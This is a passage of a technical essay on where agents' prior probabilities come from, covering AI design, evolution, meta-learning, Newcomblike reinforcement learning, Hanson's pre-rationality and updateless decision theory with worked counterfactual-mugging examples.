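Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who build AI systems must specify much that economists take as given, including where one agent ends and another begins. He adds that whoever designs an algorithm has a strong power of commitment and "might as well use it". Programs that plan security patrols already use this power by computing the best randomised schedule to commit to. Conitzer is less willing to let an agent honour a commitment that nobody made. In his example, an entity that predicts actions perfectly pays an agent $100 if it expects that the agent would otherwise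 do something disastrous for everyone. Functional decision theory generally has agents act as they would have committed themselves to act. Conitzer finds it unacceptable that the theory recommends the disastrous action even to an agent that first hears of the entity after the entity has decided not to pay.

A designer can also choose a policy without deciding what the agent should believe. Conitzer describes a car whose AI takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. It is disputed whether the AI, when it takes over, should assign a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 to the driver being careful, because half the drivers are careful but only a third of the dangerous situations involve a careful driver. Suppose braking hard does 3 units of harm with a careful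 driver and 2 units of good with a careless one. The designer can add up the effects per car, get (−3)/2 + (2 + 2)/2 = 0.5, and program the car to brake. An AI that used 1/2 and considered only the present situation would expect −0.5 from braking. Conitzer suggests that the choice of belief may not matter in practice if the designer pairs it with the right decision rule, though he adds that separating beliefs from decisions helps enormously in complex environments.

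A programmer may even have a reason to install probabilities she does not hold. In the game of chicken, suppose the other driver can read a car's program before choosing. If the program assigns probability 1 to his swerving, the car will drive on, so he swerves and the car's owner gets 7. Before writing the program, the programmer may have thought that he would swerve only two times in three.

Now suppose Bob buys a program from a different programmer. Ann's programmer gives a rise in flour prices a probability of 0.7, Bob's gives it 0.4, and each installs her own figure before either program receives any data. Ann's program will pay Bob's $55 for a contract worth $100 if prices rise and nothing otherwise, and each program expects to gain $15. Both programs have a real ex ante stage but no common prior. They would have one if a single programmer had given both programs her own probabilities,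 or if the two programmers had shared a prior. In the second case, the CPA would hold for the programs only because it already held for the people who made them.

A programmer's mistakes also carry over to her program. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulated agents that repeatedly choose between two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In some worlds, which the paper calls risky, the better lever also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a simple Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% if its prior was right and 65% if its prior put the share of risky worlds at 1%.

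The paper's infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and chooses the action with the best worst case, which protects it against a bad prior. Its catastrophe rate was also 4%. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, it typically earned about 40 less than the best possible policy, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior earned only 0.4 less.

### What natural selection maximises

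Robson and Samuelson (2019) point out in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that evolution does not purposefully design agents. Mutations introduce different ways of choosing, and the one whose carriers multiply fastest comes to dominate. The relevant distribution is therefore how often things actually happened to the animals' ancestors, not beliefs about the future.

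The result also depends on whether animals share their luck. Suppose animals breed once and then die, and their young inherit their way of choosing. A safe option yields 2.5 young per animal, while a gamble yields 1 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 3. If each animal's luck is independent, a large population of gamblers roughly triples every season and outgrows a cautious population. If the weather gives all gamblers the same outcome, their population multiplies by 1 in a bad season and by 5 in a good one. Their long-run growth factor per season is then √5, or about 2.24, so the cautious population grows faster.

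In general, let m(x) be the probability of having x young. The long-run growth rate is

ln Σ m(x) × x if the risks are independent, and Σ m(x) × ln x if everyone shares them.

When animals share the same risk, selection does not favour the policy that maximises the expected number of descendants. After ten seasons, a gambler has about 59,000 expected descendants and a cautious animal about 9,500, but the gambler's figure depends on rare runs of good seasons. Gamblers have a 38% chance of outnumbering cautious animals after ten seasons and a 10% chance after a hundred. Someone choosing a policy in advance to maximise expected descendants would gamble, but the cautious animals take over in nearly all long histories.

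An observer who assumed that these animals maximise their expected number of young would wrongly conclude that they give a good season a probability below 3/8, since at 3/8 the gamble would be worth 1 × 5/8 + 5 × 3/8 = 2.5. In fact, good seasons come half the time, and the animals may have no opinion about them. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that behaviour selected under shared risk may not fit expected utility theory at all. Selection can even favour a gamble that gives each animal worse odds, such as an independent gamble on 1 or 4.9 young over a shared gamble on 1 or 5.

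How much shared risk seems to slow growth depends on what one compares it with. Multiplying by 1 or 5 over a season is the same as growing continuously at a rate of 0 or 1.61. A population that always grew at the average of these rates would also multiply by 2.24, so by this comparison the risk doesn't slow growth. Robatto and Szentes studied such continuous growth in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, and Robson and Samuelson explain that the two approaches agree about which lotteries selection favours. They also find that shared risk to birth rates does slow growth, even by this comparison, if animals must mature before they can breed.

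Selection also need not make animals alike. In the weather example, a lineage does better still if a random third of each generation gambles. The lineage then doubles in bad seasons and multiplies by 3⅓ in good ones, for a geometric mean of 2.58. Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion*, prove that a population facing shared risk grows fastest when its members have a range of attitudes to risk. The boldest members would give up the gamble only for a safe option worth at least its ordinary average, here 3, while the most cautious would accept its harmonic mean, 1.67. Our observer would conclude that the bold and the cautious had different priors, although a single process shaped both in the same environment.

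Risk that runs in families has the opposite effect from risk that everyone shares. In *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, Heller and Robson (2021) consider animals with a yearly birth rate of 5% with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. If each newborn drew its own rate, the population would grow by 0.5% a year. If instead the young inherit their parent's rate and each animal draws a new one about once a century, successful families make up a growing share of the population, and the paper's formula gives a growth rate of 4.1%. A type that takes this gamble therefore outgrows one with a safe rate of 4%, and it chooses as if the 5% rate had a probability above 0.8. Heller and Robson suggest that this may be why people like lotteries with a small chance of a large prize.

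### Desires that do the work of beliefs

Ancestral experience may also affect what animals want. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a Simon Fraser University seminar abstract, explains why evolution did not lead people to care only about having offspring. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for people, but only the individual knows where the food is today. If people desire food and use their own information to find it, they can make the best choice without knowing why food matters.

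In *Information, Evolution and Utility*, Swinkels and Samuelson (2006) use differences in information to explain why evolution might produce seemingly irrational tastes, such as those that depend on tempting options a person did not choose. They suggest that moths fly towards light because they cannot assess the benefits of meeting other moths there. They also report Robson's argument that an animal that valued only descendants would have too few observations to learn which foods were useful, but could learn much faster if it also valued certain nutrients.

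This makes it harder to find a prior in evolved behaviour. Suppose a fruit is nourishing three times out of four, and is worth 4 to an animal when it is nourishing and 0 when it isn't. The animal might want nourishment and assign probability 3/4 to the fruit being nourishing, or it might have no belief about nourishment and just like the fruit, valuing it at 3. It eats the fruit in the same situations either way, but we can say that its ancestors' environment gave it a probability only if it has the belief.

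### Training distributions

Engineers choose the cases on which they train a neural network. In meta-learning, they train it on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Suppose each task is to predict the tosses of a new coin, and the engineers make every bias equally likely. After each toss, training penalises the network by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the result.

Among the tasks that begin with three heads in four tosses, the next toss lands heads two thirds of the time. If the network gives heads a probability of q after such a start, its average penalty is

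−(2/3) × ln q − (1/3) × ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q is 2/3. The same reasoning applies to every other start. The network with the lowest possible penalty therefore makes the forecasts of a Bayesian whose prior is the engineers' distribution, though it need not store a probability for any coin's bias. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, described the general result: training turns a hard problem of inference into the simpler one of fitting a function to data.

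In the experiments in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian agent for their tasks. Networks may not do so on harder tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats it as an important question whether they can approach the Bayesian solution at all or mostly operate in a way that Bayesian theory describes poorly. Even a perfect score in training does not determine what a network will do with inputs that never occur there, just as maximising expected payoff ex ante does not determine what a player does as a type with probability zero.

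If the engineers had mostly used fair coins, a network could have output 13/24 after the same four tosses, matching the second person in the earlier coin disagreement. Two companies' networks can therefore lack a common prior for the same reason that two programmers' programs can.

The engineers' own beliefs need not match the training distribution either. They might put a child in the road on one training trip in ten to give a self-driving car enough practice, although they think this happens on one real trip in 100,000. Suppose a certain blurred shape is ten times as likely to appear in the camera image when a child is there. A car that had learned the training distribution perfectly would give the shape a 53% chance of being a child. The engineers would put the chance at about 1 in 10,000. They may have wanted a car this cautious, but its prior matches neither their beliefs nor the real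 frequency.

### When the environment responds to the policy

The network's prediction does not affect how a coin lands, but people respond to what they expect a machine to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers do not know which kind of day it is, so the car has fewer accidents on careful days and loses little time. Once a fleet is known for careful driving, people start to cut in front of its cars, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

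They studied learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action it takes is the best available given that it follows that policy.

A ratifiable policy may be far from the best one. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expects the player to leave the transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque one holds 10 or nothing. If the player takes only the opaque box with probability p, that box is full with probability p. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Because taking both always earns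 5 more, the learner does it more and more often until p is zero. It then earns 5 a round, whereas a policy of always taking one box would have earned 10.

The council's scheme leads to the same result. Suppose a program learns by facing the scheme thousands of times, with low costs half the time. Whenever costs are low, contributing earns −3 and refusing earns 0, so the program learns to refuse, although a policy of contributing would earn 0.5 on average. The program was trained before it saw Ann's accounts, but a real earlier stage does not by itself produce the policy that is best from that stage. In training, the program compared actions separately at each cost level, as Ann would at the interim stage.

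In some problems, the learner never settles on a policy. Suppose a traveller has to choose between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict his policy, goes to the same one. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the best record cannot randomise evenly, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also found problems in which learners that randomise more smoothly fail to settle.

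Later work on performative reinforcement learning, in which a policy changes its own environment, also distinguishes between stable and optimal policies. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates, while an optimal policy does best when its effect on the environment is taken into account. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods retrained the policy repeatedly and aimed only for stability. Its goal is an algorithm that reaches the optimum. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that mixtures of policies can converge to a local form of stability without the usual limits on how strongly the environment reacts.

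Methods that assign values to whole policies can avoid the problem. Aryal and colleagues' agent does this in a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. It takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. But the agent is given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment does not show that an agent could learn this policy from its rewards.

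A person who grades an agent's actions also brings her own beliefs into training. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who bases the score on the results she expects. Two decision theories then guide the agent, the one it uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. For instance, if the overseer judged the program's whole policy by her own prior, she could reward it for contributing to the scheme even when costs were low.

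Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether an agent that considers only what its actions cause can reach the best ex ante policy from its present standpoint. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may wonder whether it is the simulation. Suppose that when Ann's costs are high, the council makes its prediction by simulating a low-cost Ann. Someone who sees low costs could be the real Ann, whose contribution costs her 3, or the simulation, whose contribution earns the real Ann 4. If she thinks she is the real Ann with probability w and the simulation with probability 1 − w, contributing is worth 4(1 − w) − 3w. This is the same as the ex ante value of contributing, so she still needs a value for w.

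Cooper and colleagues add that the answer can depend on how early the ex ante standpoint is. If a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, nothing the agent decides later can affect the prediction. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would take both boxes even if it could commit at any time after birth, but whoever chose its genes could have had a reason to make it take only one.

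### Beliefs about where a prior came from

An agent may find out that a programmer, its genes or a training set gave it its probabilities. Hanson's argument for common priors concerns what it should then think. Ordinary models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so players in them cannot wonder how they came to have it. Hanson therefore introduced a pre-prior, a distribution over combinations of an ordinary state and an assignment of priors to people. Let qᵢ be agent i's pre-prior and let p₁, …, pₙ be the priors that the n agents receive. His pre-rationality condition is that, for every event E,

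qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Agent i's prior should match the probabilities she would get by updating her pre-prior on which prior each agent received. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

The right-hand side contains only agent i's own prior, so once she takes that into account, learning anyone else's prior gives her no further information about E. This makes the earlier point about hopeful Ann and gloomy Bob precise. In that example, their inherited temperaments might lead Ann to give a new bakery a 0.7 chance of survival and Bob to give it 0.4. The condition then requires Ann's pre-prior to assign survival a probability of 0.7 given their actual temperaments and 0.4 given that the temperaments were swapped. But under Mendel's rules of inheritance, such a swap has no connection with bakeries, so the two probabilities should be equal.

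Hanson applies the condition to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he sums up what people must believe to keep such differing priors: "my prior had special origins".

He allows that people may rely on the average attitude of their species, since humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher world. But selection does not always favour accurate beliefs. If the cautious animals in the weather example really believed the probability of a good season was below 3/8, they would fail Hanson's condition once they knew their history, because good seasons came half the time.

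*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's objection, in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other coins. Hanson's pre-rationality condition would require the robot to think that the programmer's toss was connected with the others, which it has good reason to deny. The robot obeys all the laws of probability but fails the condition, and the condition does not specify which probability it should adopt instead. Hanson replied that one can propose a constraint on rational belief without having a complete method for becoming rational.

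The robot's position seems wrong, as would that of a person who learned that somebody had just changed her prior at random with a brain probe. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* suggests that a designer could deal with some cases in advance, for example by programming a robot to restore its earlier probabilities when it finds evidence that cosmic rays have altered its memory. Dai's robot, however, has no earlier probabilities to restore.

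The condition also has force only for an agent that thinks it could have had another prior. The person with the brain probe had a different prior a few minutes ago. It is less clear that Dai's robot could have been the one the other toss would have produced, just as it was unclear whether an empty shell could become either Ann or Bob. If an agent assigns zero probability to having had another prior, the conditional probabilities in Hanson's argument about swapped priors are undefined. An agent can also object that it has to judge the origin of its prior by some standard, which has an origin too.

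These replies are weaker when an agent accepts that it differs from another only by chance. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs were made on the same production line, and a random number generator set one program's prior probability of a rise in flour prices to 0.7 and the other's to 0.4. If both programs know this, neither can give a reason why its own number should be more accurate. Hanson's condition then rules out their disagreement, but it allows any number they share.

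## Which prior an updateless agent optimizes against

Most agents that inherit a prior update it and act on the resulting beliefs. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that is best by the original prior, whatever it has since observed. In ordinary games it acts as an updating agent would, so nobody needs to ask where the prior came from. In some other problems, a probability from the ex ante stage still determines what the agent does after it has learned the truth.

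### Choosing a policy before looking

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asked how an AI should choose its output, given its own source code and an input that contains all its memories and observations. His algorithm has a list of programs that might describe the world, a weight for each, and a utility function over the ways they could run. Some of these programs contain the algorithm itself, or something that always produces the same output. When an input arrives, the algorithm works out how each possible output would affect all the programs and picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets a program's weight to zero because of an observation.

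An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, somebody draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the agent must state a probability that the next ball is red. If it gives every order of the balls the same weight, its best policy is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. It states 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as a Bayesian would.

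This first version chose its output for one input at a time, and Dai later found a flaw in it, which *UDT1.01* recounts. Suppose that two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and that each earns $10 if they pick different letters. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer A or B. But the policy "A for 1, B for 2" always wins. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the corrected version formally. For every function f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

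EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It finds the best function before looking at any input, and then applies it to whatever input it receives.

Harsanyi's players could also compare whole policies ex ante, but M lets the world respond to the policy itself, as the town council did when it predicted whether Ann would contribute.

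### A coin that has already landed

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains the rules and asks for the money. The agent had never heard of the game and will never meet Omega again, so it had no chance to commit in advance and has no reputation to protect.

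Let h be the prior probability of heads. A policy of paying is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100,

and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore better exactly when h is above 1/101. With h = 1/2 it is worth $4,950. The agent now knows that the coin landed tails, so its present credence in heads is zero, and on that credence paying just loses $100. An updateless agent uses the 1/2 and pays.

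The usual argument for paying concerns consistency. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents who follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay Omega, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. They therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves in advance. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that an agent can refuse without being inconsistent if it foresees its refusal and plans accordingly, because it never departs from a plan. Another commenter replies that such an agent would still replace its own decision rule before the toss if it could.

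A symmetrical version of the game makes the case for paying stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while one that never pays gains nothing. Paying therefore beats refusing in the actual world, without counting gains in a world where the coin landed differently. But an extreme prior still changes the best policy. If h is below 1/101, the agent does best to pay only after heads, because it then collects $10,000 after tails without paying.

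### The driver at the exit

Game theorists have argued about a similar problem that involves neither a coin nor a predictor. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997. A driver sits in a bar and plans his way home along a road with two exits that look the same. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so his plan has to treat both alike. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he expects

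4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Later he arrives at an exit. His plan always takes him to the first exit and takes him to the second two times in three, so he might give probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he holds that belief fixed and chooses p again for this exit and any later one. He now expects

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He has seen nothing that he did not foresee in the bar, yet he wants a different plan.

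Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that a driver at an exit can choose only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he would continue there with probability 2/3, continuing and exiting at this one both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. On their account, he can choose for both exits together only at the planning stage.

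So it matters whether there was a planning stage. Suppose instead that the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver expects to continue at the other exit, he should continue here too. But if he expects to exit there, he should exit here, because continuing would only bring him to the exit that is worth 0. Either habit can therefore last, and a driver who finds himself on the road without having planned may be stuck with the worse one. An updateless driver always continues, even if there was no planning stage, because that is the best policy for the whole journey. He doesn't need a prior to work this out, since the only chance in the problem comes from his own randomising. In Omega's game, an updateless agent needs both an imagined planning stage and a probability to use there.

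### Where the probability comes from

When Omega tosses a fair coin, most ways of choosing a prior give heads a probability of 1/2. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* replaces the coin with an urn that holds one marble, either red or blue. If the marble is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units, provided the agent would have paid after blue. Paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of red is above 1/2. But the agent has studied the urn for years, and its opinion has changed many times. Suppose it gave red a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.7 after one test and 0.4 after another. It should pay if 0.7 is used as the prior and refuse if 0.4 is used.

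The agent must also decide how much of what it knows about Omega to set aside. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined another predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of the two, with prior probability n that it is No-mega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − n), and refusing is worth 10,000n, so the agent should pay only if n is below about 0.33. An agent that initially thought the two equally likely would refuse Omega even after meeting it. If the agent instead takes the meeting with Omega into account but ignores the result of the toss, it pays. The rule "use the prior" is therefore incomplete without a choice of which facts to take into account and which to ignore.

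One simple rule would be to use the agent's earliest actual credences. The agent really held them, nobody can adjust them later to suit the case, and a policy chosen at the start covers every bargain the agent will ever meet. However, the agent knows little at that stage. As Abram Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), problems like Omega's assume that the agent's prior matches the story, whereas a real agent has to learn what situation it is in. To learn this, it needs a broad prior that gives real weight to many strange worlds.

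Demski's example of a strange world is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for choosing as updating agents do. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1%, and the lizards pay $1 million to anyone whose policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. Paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The agent therefore refuses, even after decades of evidence that it lives on Earth. A commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian might also avoid apples all her life because she thinks God rewards people for it after death. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower her probability for such a God. The updateless agent keeps weighting Lizard World at 1%, whatever it observes.

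An agent could instead use its credences from when it committed to being updateless. By then it may have learned that there are no lizards, and it actually wanted the policy it adopts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such behaviour is easier to accept as cooperation with one's past self than as a theory of rational choice. This requires a past self who actually wanted the agent to pay. An agent that first considers the matter when Omega asks for the money already knows the coin landed tails, so committing then gives it no reason to pay.

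When an agent commits is also partly accidental. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that competition will push agents to commit too early. In chicken, the first driver to visibly throw away her steering wheel wins. AI systems that expect to bargain with each other may likewise rush to commit before they have thought carefully, and then remain bound by a poorly informed prior.

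A machine's designer may have been better informed than the machine was when it first started running. In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent would imagine the table its designer would write if she had enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input, and then follow it. The designer really held her prior at an earlier time, just as Ann's programmer really had an opinion about Ann's costs. But if a person built a machine that built the agent, the rule does not specify which of them is the creator. The agent's behavior also depends on the designer's decision theory. A designer who considers only what her choices cause, and who believes that Omega made its prediction before she began to write, would program the machine to refuse.

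We might try to avoid these accidents of an agent's history by using an ideal prior, the one an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. Agents that used it would agree with each other, and each could justify its probabilities without referring to when it was switched on. A commenter on Demski's essay thinks that working out what our priors should contain is part of philosophy. Demski also wants some standard for priors, but notes that accuracy cannot be the only one, because the most accurate prior for Omega's coin gives tails a probability of 1, and an agent that used it would never pay. However, there is no agreement on what the ideal prior is. The principle of indifference does not settle the question, and very broad priors bring back the problem with the lizards.

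Finally, the weights may express how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, rather than how probable that world is. Dai's framework allows this because it treats the weights as part of what the agent wants. This proposal explains better than the others why the agent should ignore the result of the toss. An agent that learns the coin landed tails may have to give up a belief about the coin, but it can still care just as much about what happens in the world where it landed heads. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to have been ignorant of the result.

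The drawback is that an agent may care about almost anything. If it cares only about the world it is actually in, it gives the heads world no weight once it sees tails, and refuses to pay without making a mistake. Dai discusses such self-centred values in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He observes that they are not stable under reflection, and that updateless decision theory deals with them only by assuming that the agent has none. He is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track. An agent that repeatedly gives up money for the sake of worlds that never came about will also end up poorer in this one than an agent that doesn't.

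### A digit of π

The proposals give different answers when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega asks for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8, is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were even.

Suppose an agent's designer never looked up this digit. The agent works it out one morning, commits to being updateless at noon, and meets Omega in the evening.

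| Source of the prior | Weight on an odd digit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Its earliest credences, before it could calculate | 1/2 | Pays |
| Its credences at noon | 0 | Refuses |
| Its designer's credences | 1/2 | Pays |
| An ideal reasoner who lacks evidence but knows all of mathematics | 0 | Refuses |
| Equal concern for odd and even worlds | 1/2 | Pays |

An ideal prior could also leave out mathematical knowledge, but someone would have to specify how much, because an agent that knew no mathematics could not calculate which policy is best. The last row has a different problem, since the agent would have to care about worlds that could not exist.

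*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) presents a strong argument for paying. Suppose an AI cannot yet calculate the digit and has to write a program that will face Omega on its behalf, with plenty of computing power. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI treats its ignorance of mathematics like any other uncertainty, it gives each result a probability of 1/2 and accepts. The program must then pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the same conflict between a "stupid" agent that should agree to pay and a "smart" one that can calculate the digit.

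The argument assumes that Omega's question makes sense. When a coin decides, Omega can find out what an agent would do after tails by running the agent's program with "tails" as input. It can't do the same with an agent that calculates the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, every correct calculation will give odd, so a straightforward simulation would always show the agent paying, even if it planned to pay only for odd digits. Nesov therefore has Omega replace the result of the calculation with "even" and check what the altered program does. A commenter objected that the result depends on how Omega makes the change, and asked whether Nesov would also pay if the number were simply 0. To predict what an agent would do if 0 were odd, Omega would have to rewrite nearly everything the agent knows about numbers.

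One response is to update on calculations but not on observations. A commenter on Soto's essay favours this rule because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking. Under this rule, the agent would pay after a coin toss but refuse after working out a digit. Soto doubts that mathematical knowledge can always be separated from knowledge of the world. He also worries that the rule works only if others follow it, because agents that ignore some of their calculations might exploit those that don't.

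### The same coin every week

Demski invented another test, in which Omega returns every week forever and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. If money has constant value, repetition multiplies the gains and losses equally, so the threshold is still 1/101. An agent with a prior of 1/2 keeps paying $5,200 a year.

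Many people who would pay once begin to doubt the policy by the hundredth week. Choosing a different prior from the table cannot remove the doubt, since any prior there that favours paying once favours paying forever. Demski therefore considers letting the prior change over time. Under the condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent chooses at each time using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time also advances without limit.

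Suppose that in week t the agent uses the beliefs it held in week √t, and that it learns the result of the toss in week 10. It pays until week 99. In week 100 it starts to use its beliefs from week 10, which include the fact that the coin landed tails, and it stops paying. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would pay every time, because its older beliefs never include the latest toss. It would gain $4,950 a week on average. So the rule keeps most of the benefit of being updateless without making the agent pay forever for one toss.

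Demski also presents the opposing case, in a dialogue with an imaginary critic. The critic argues that an agent departs from what looks best in its actual world only when it has a good reason according to its original prior, and that Eventual Learning requires it to ignore that reason once enough time has passed. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself so that it kept paying. Demski replies that the critic trusts the prior too much. If a person can see that a broad prior contains nonsense, a rational agent may see it too and want to rewrite itself to become less updateless. He knows of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would choose to stay as it is.

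Cole Wyeth, who worked on the reflective oracles described earlier, makes a related criticism in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He accepts that consistency has been a useful standard for rational agents, but argues that in extreme cases it can conflict with learning. The weekly game is such a case, because an agent that is perfectly consistent with its first opinion can never learn, in any way that affects its choices, that the opinion was bad.

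Demski also suggests that possible worlds should bargain with each other, so that no world gives up too much. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. The agent maximises the product of its wealth in the two worlds instead of its average wealth, as in John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

| Times the agent would pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
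| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then refuse. We can describe this as a prior that changes with the size of the bargain. Near any row of the table, maximising the product weights a dollar in each world in inverse proportion to the wealth there. The weight on heads is 1/2 before any payments, about 1.4% after two and about 0.7% after three, so it falls below Omega's threshold of 1/101 between the second payment and the third. A fair coin would then have a weight of 1/2 only for small stakes. Demski presents this as a toy model and sees a gap in it, because the tails world gains nothing by paying and so has no reason to bargain unless the deal is part of a larger exchange in which it sometimes benefits.

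### Revising the prior without updating

A prior can be bad because it omits a possibility. Macé and colleagues study what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of one it had never considered. In their version of chicken, the other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only she drives on, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to drive on no matter what he does, he will swerve.

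But he might, with prior probability c, be a stubborn driver who always drives on. Driving on regardless is then worth −10c to Alice, and a policy of swerving whenever he drives on is worth −1, so she should drive on regardless only if c is below 1/10. Suppose c is 1/20 and she sees him drive on. She can now be certain that he is stubborn, because a driver who predicted her policy would have swerved. An updateless Alice drives on anyway and crashes.

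Suppose Alice has never thought of stubborn drivers. She adopts the policy of driving on, sees the other driver do the same, and only then realises that such people exist. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to stubborn drivers at the start, had she thought of them. If her answer is 1/2, driving on regardless would have been worth −5, so she switches to the other policy and swerves. She has not updated in the Bayesian sense, because although his driving on made her think of the new possibility, she doesn't count it as evidence that he is stubborn.

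A driver who is not stubborn can exploit this. He foresees that if he drives on, Alice will think of stubborn drivers and swerve, so he drives on and she gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have made him swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its prior except when doing so would leave it open to exploitation. If Alice is this kind of agent, she keeps driving on and crashes whenever the other driver is stubborn. Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded agent because, by its revised prior, a certain loss of 1 is better than an even chance of losing 10.

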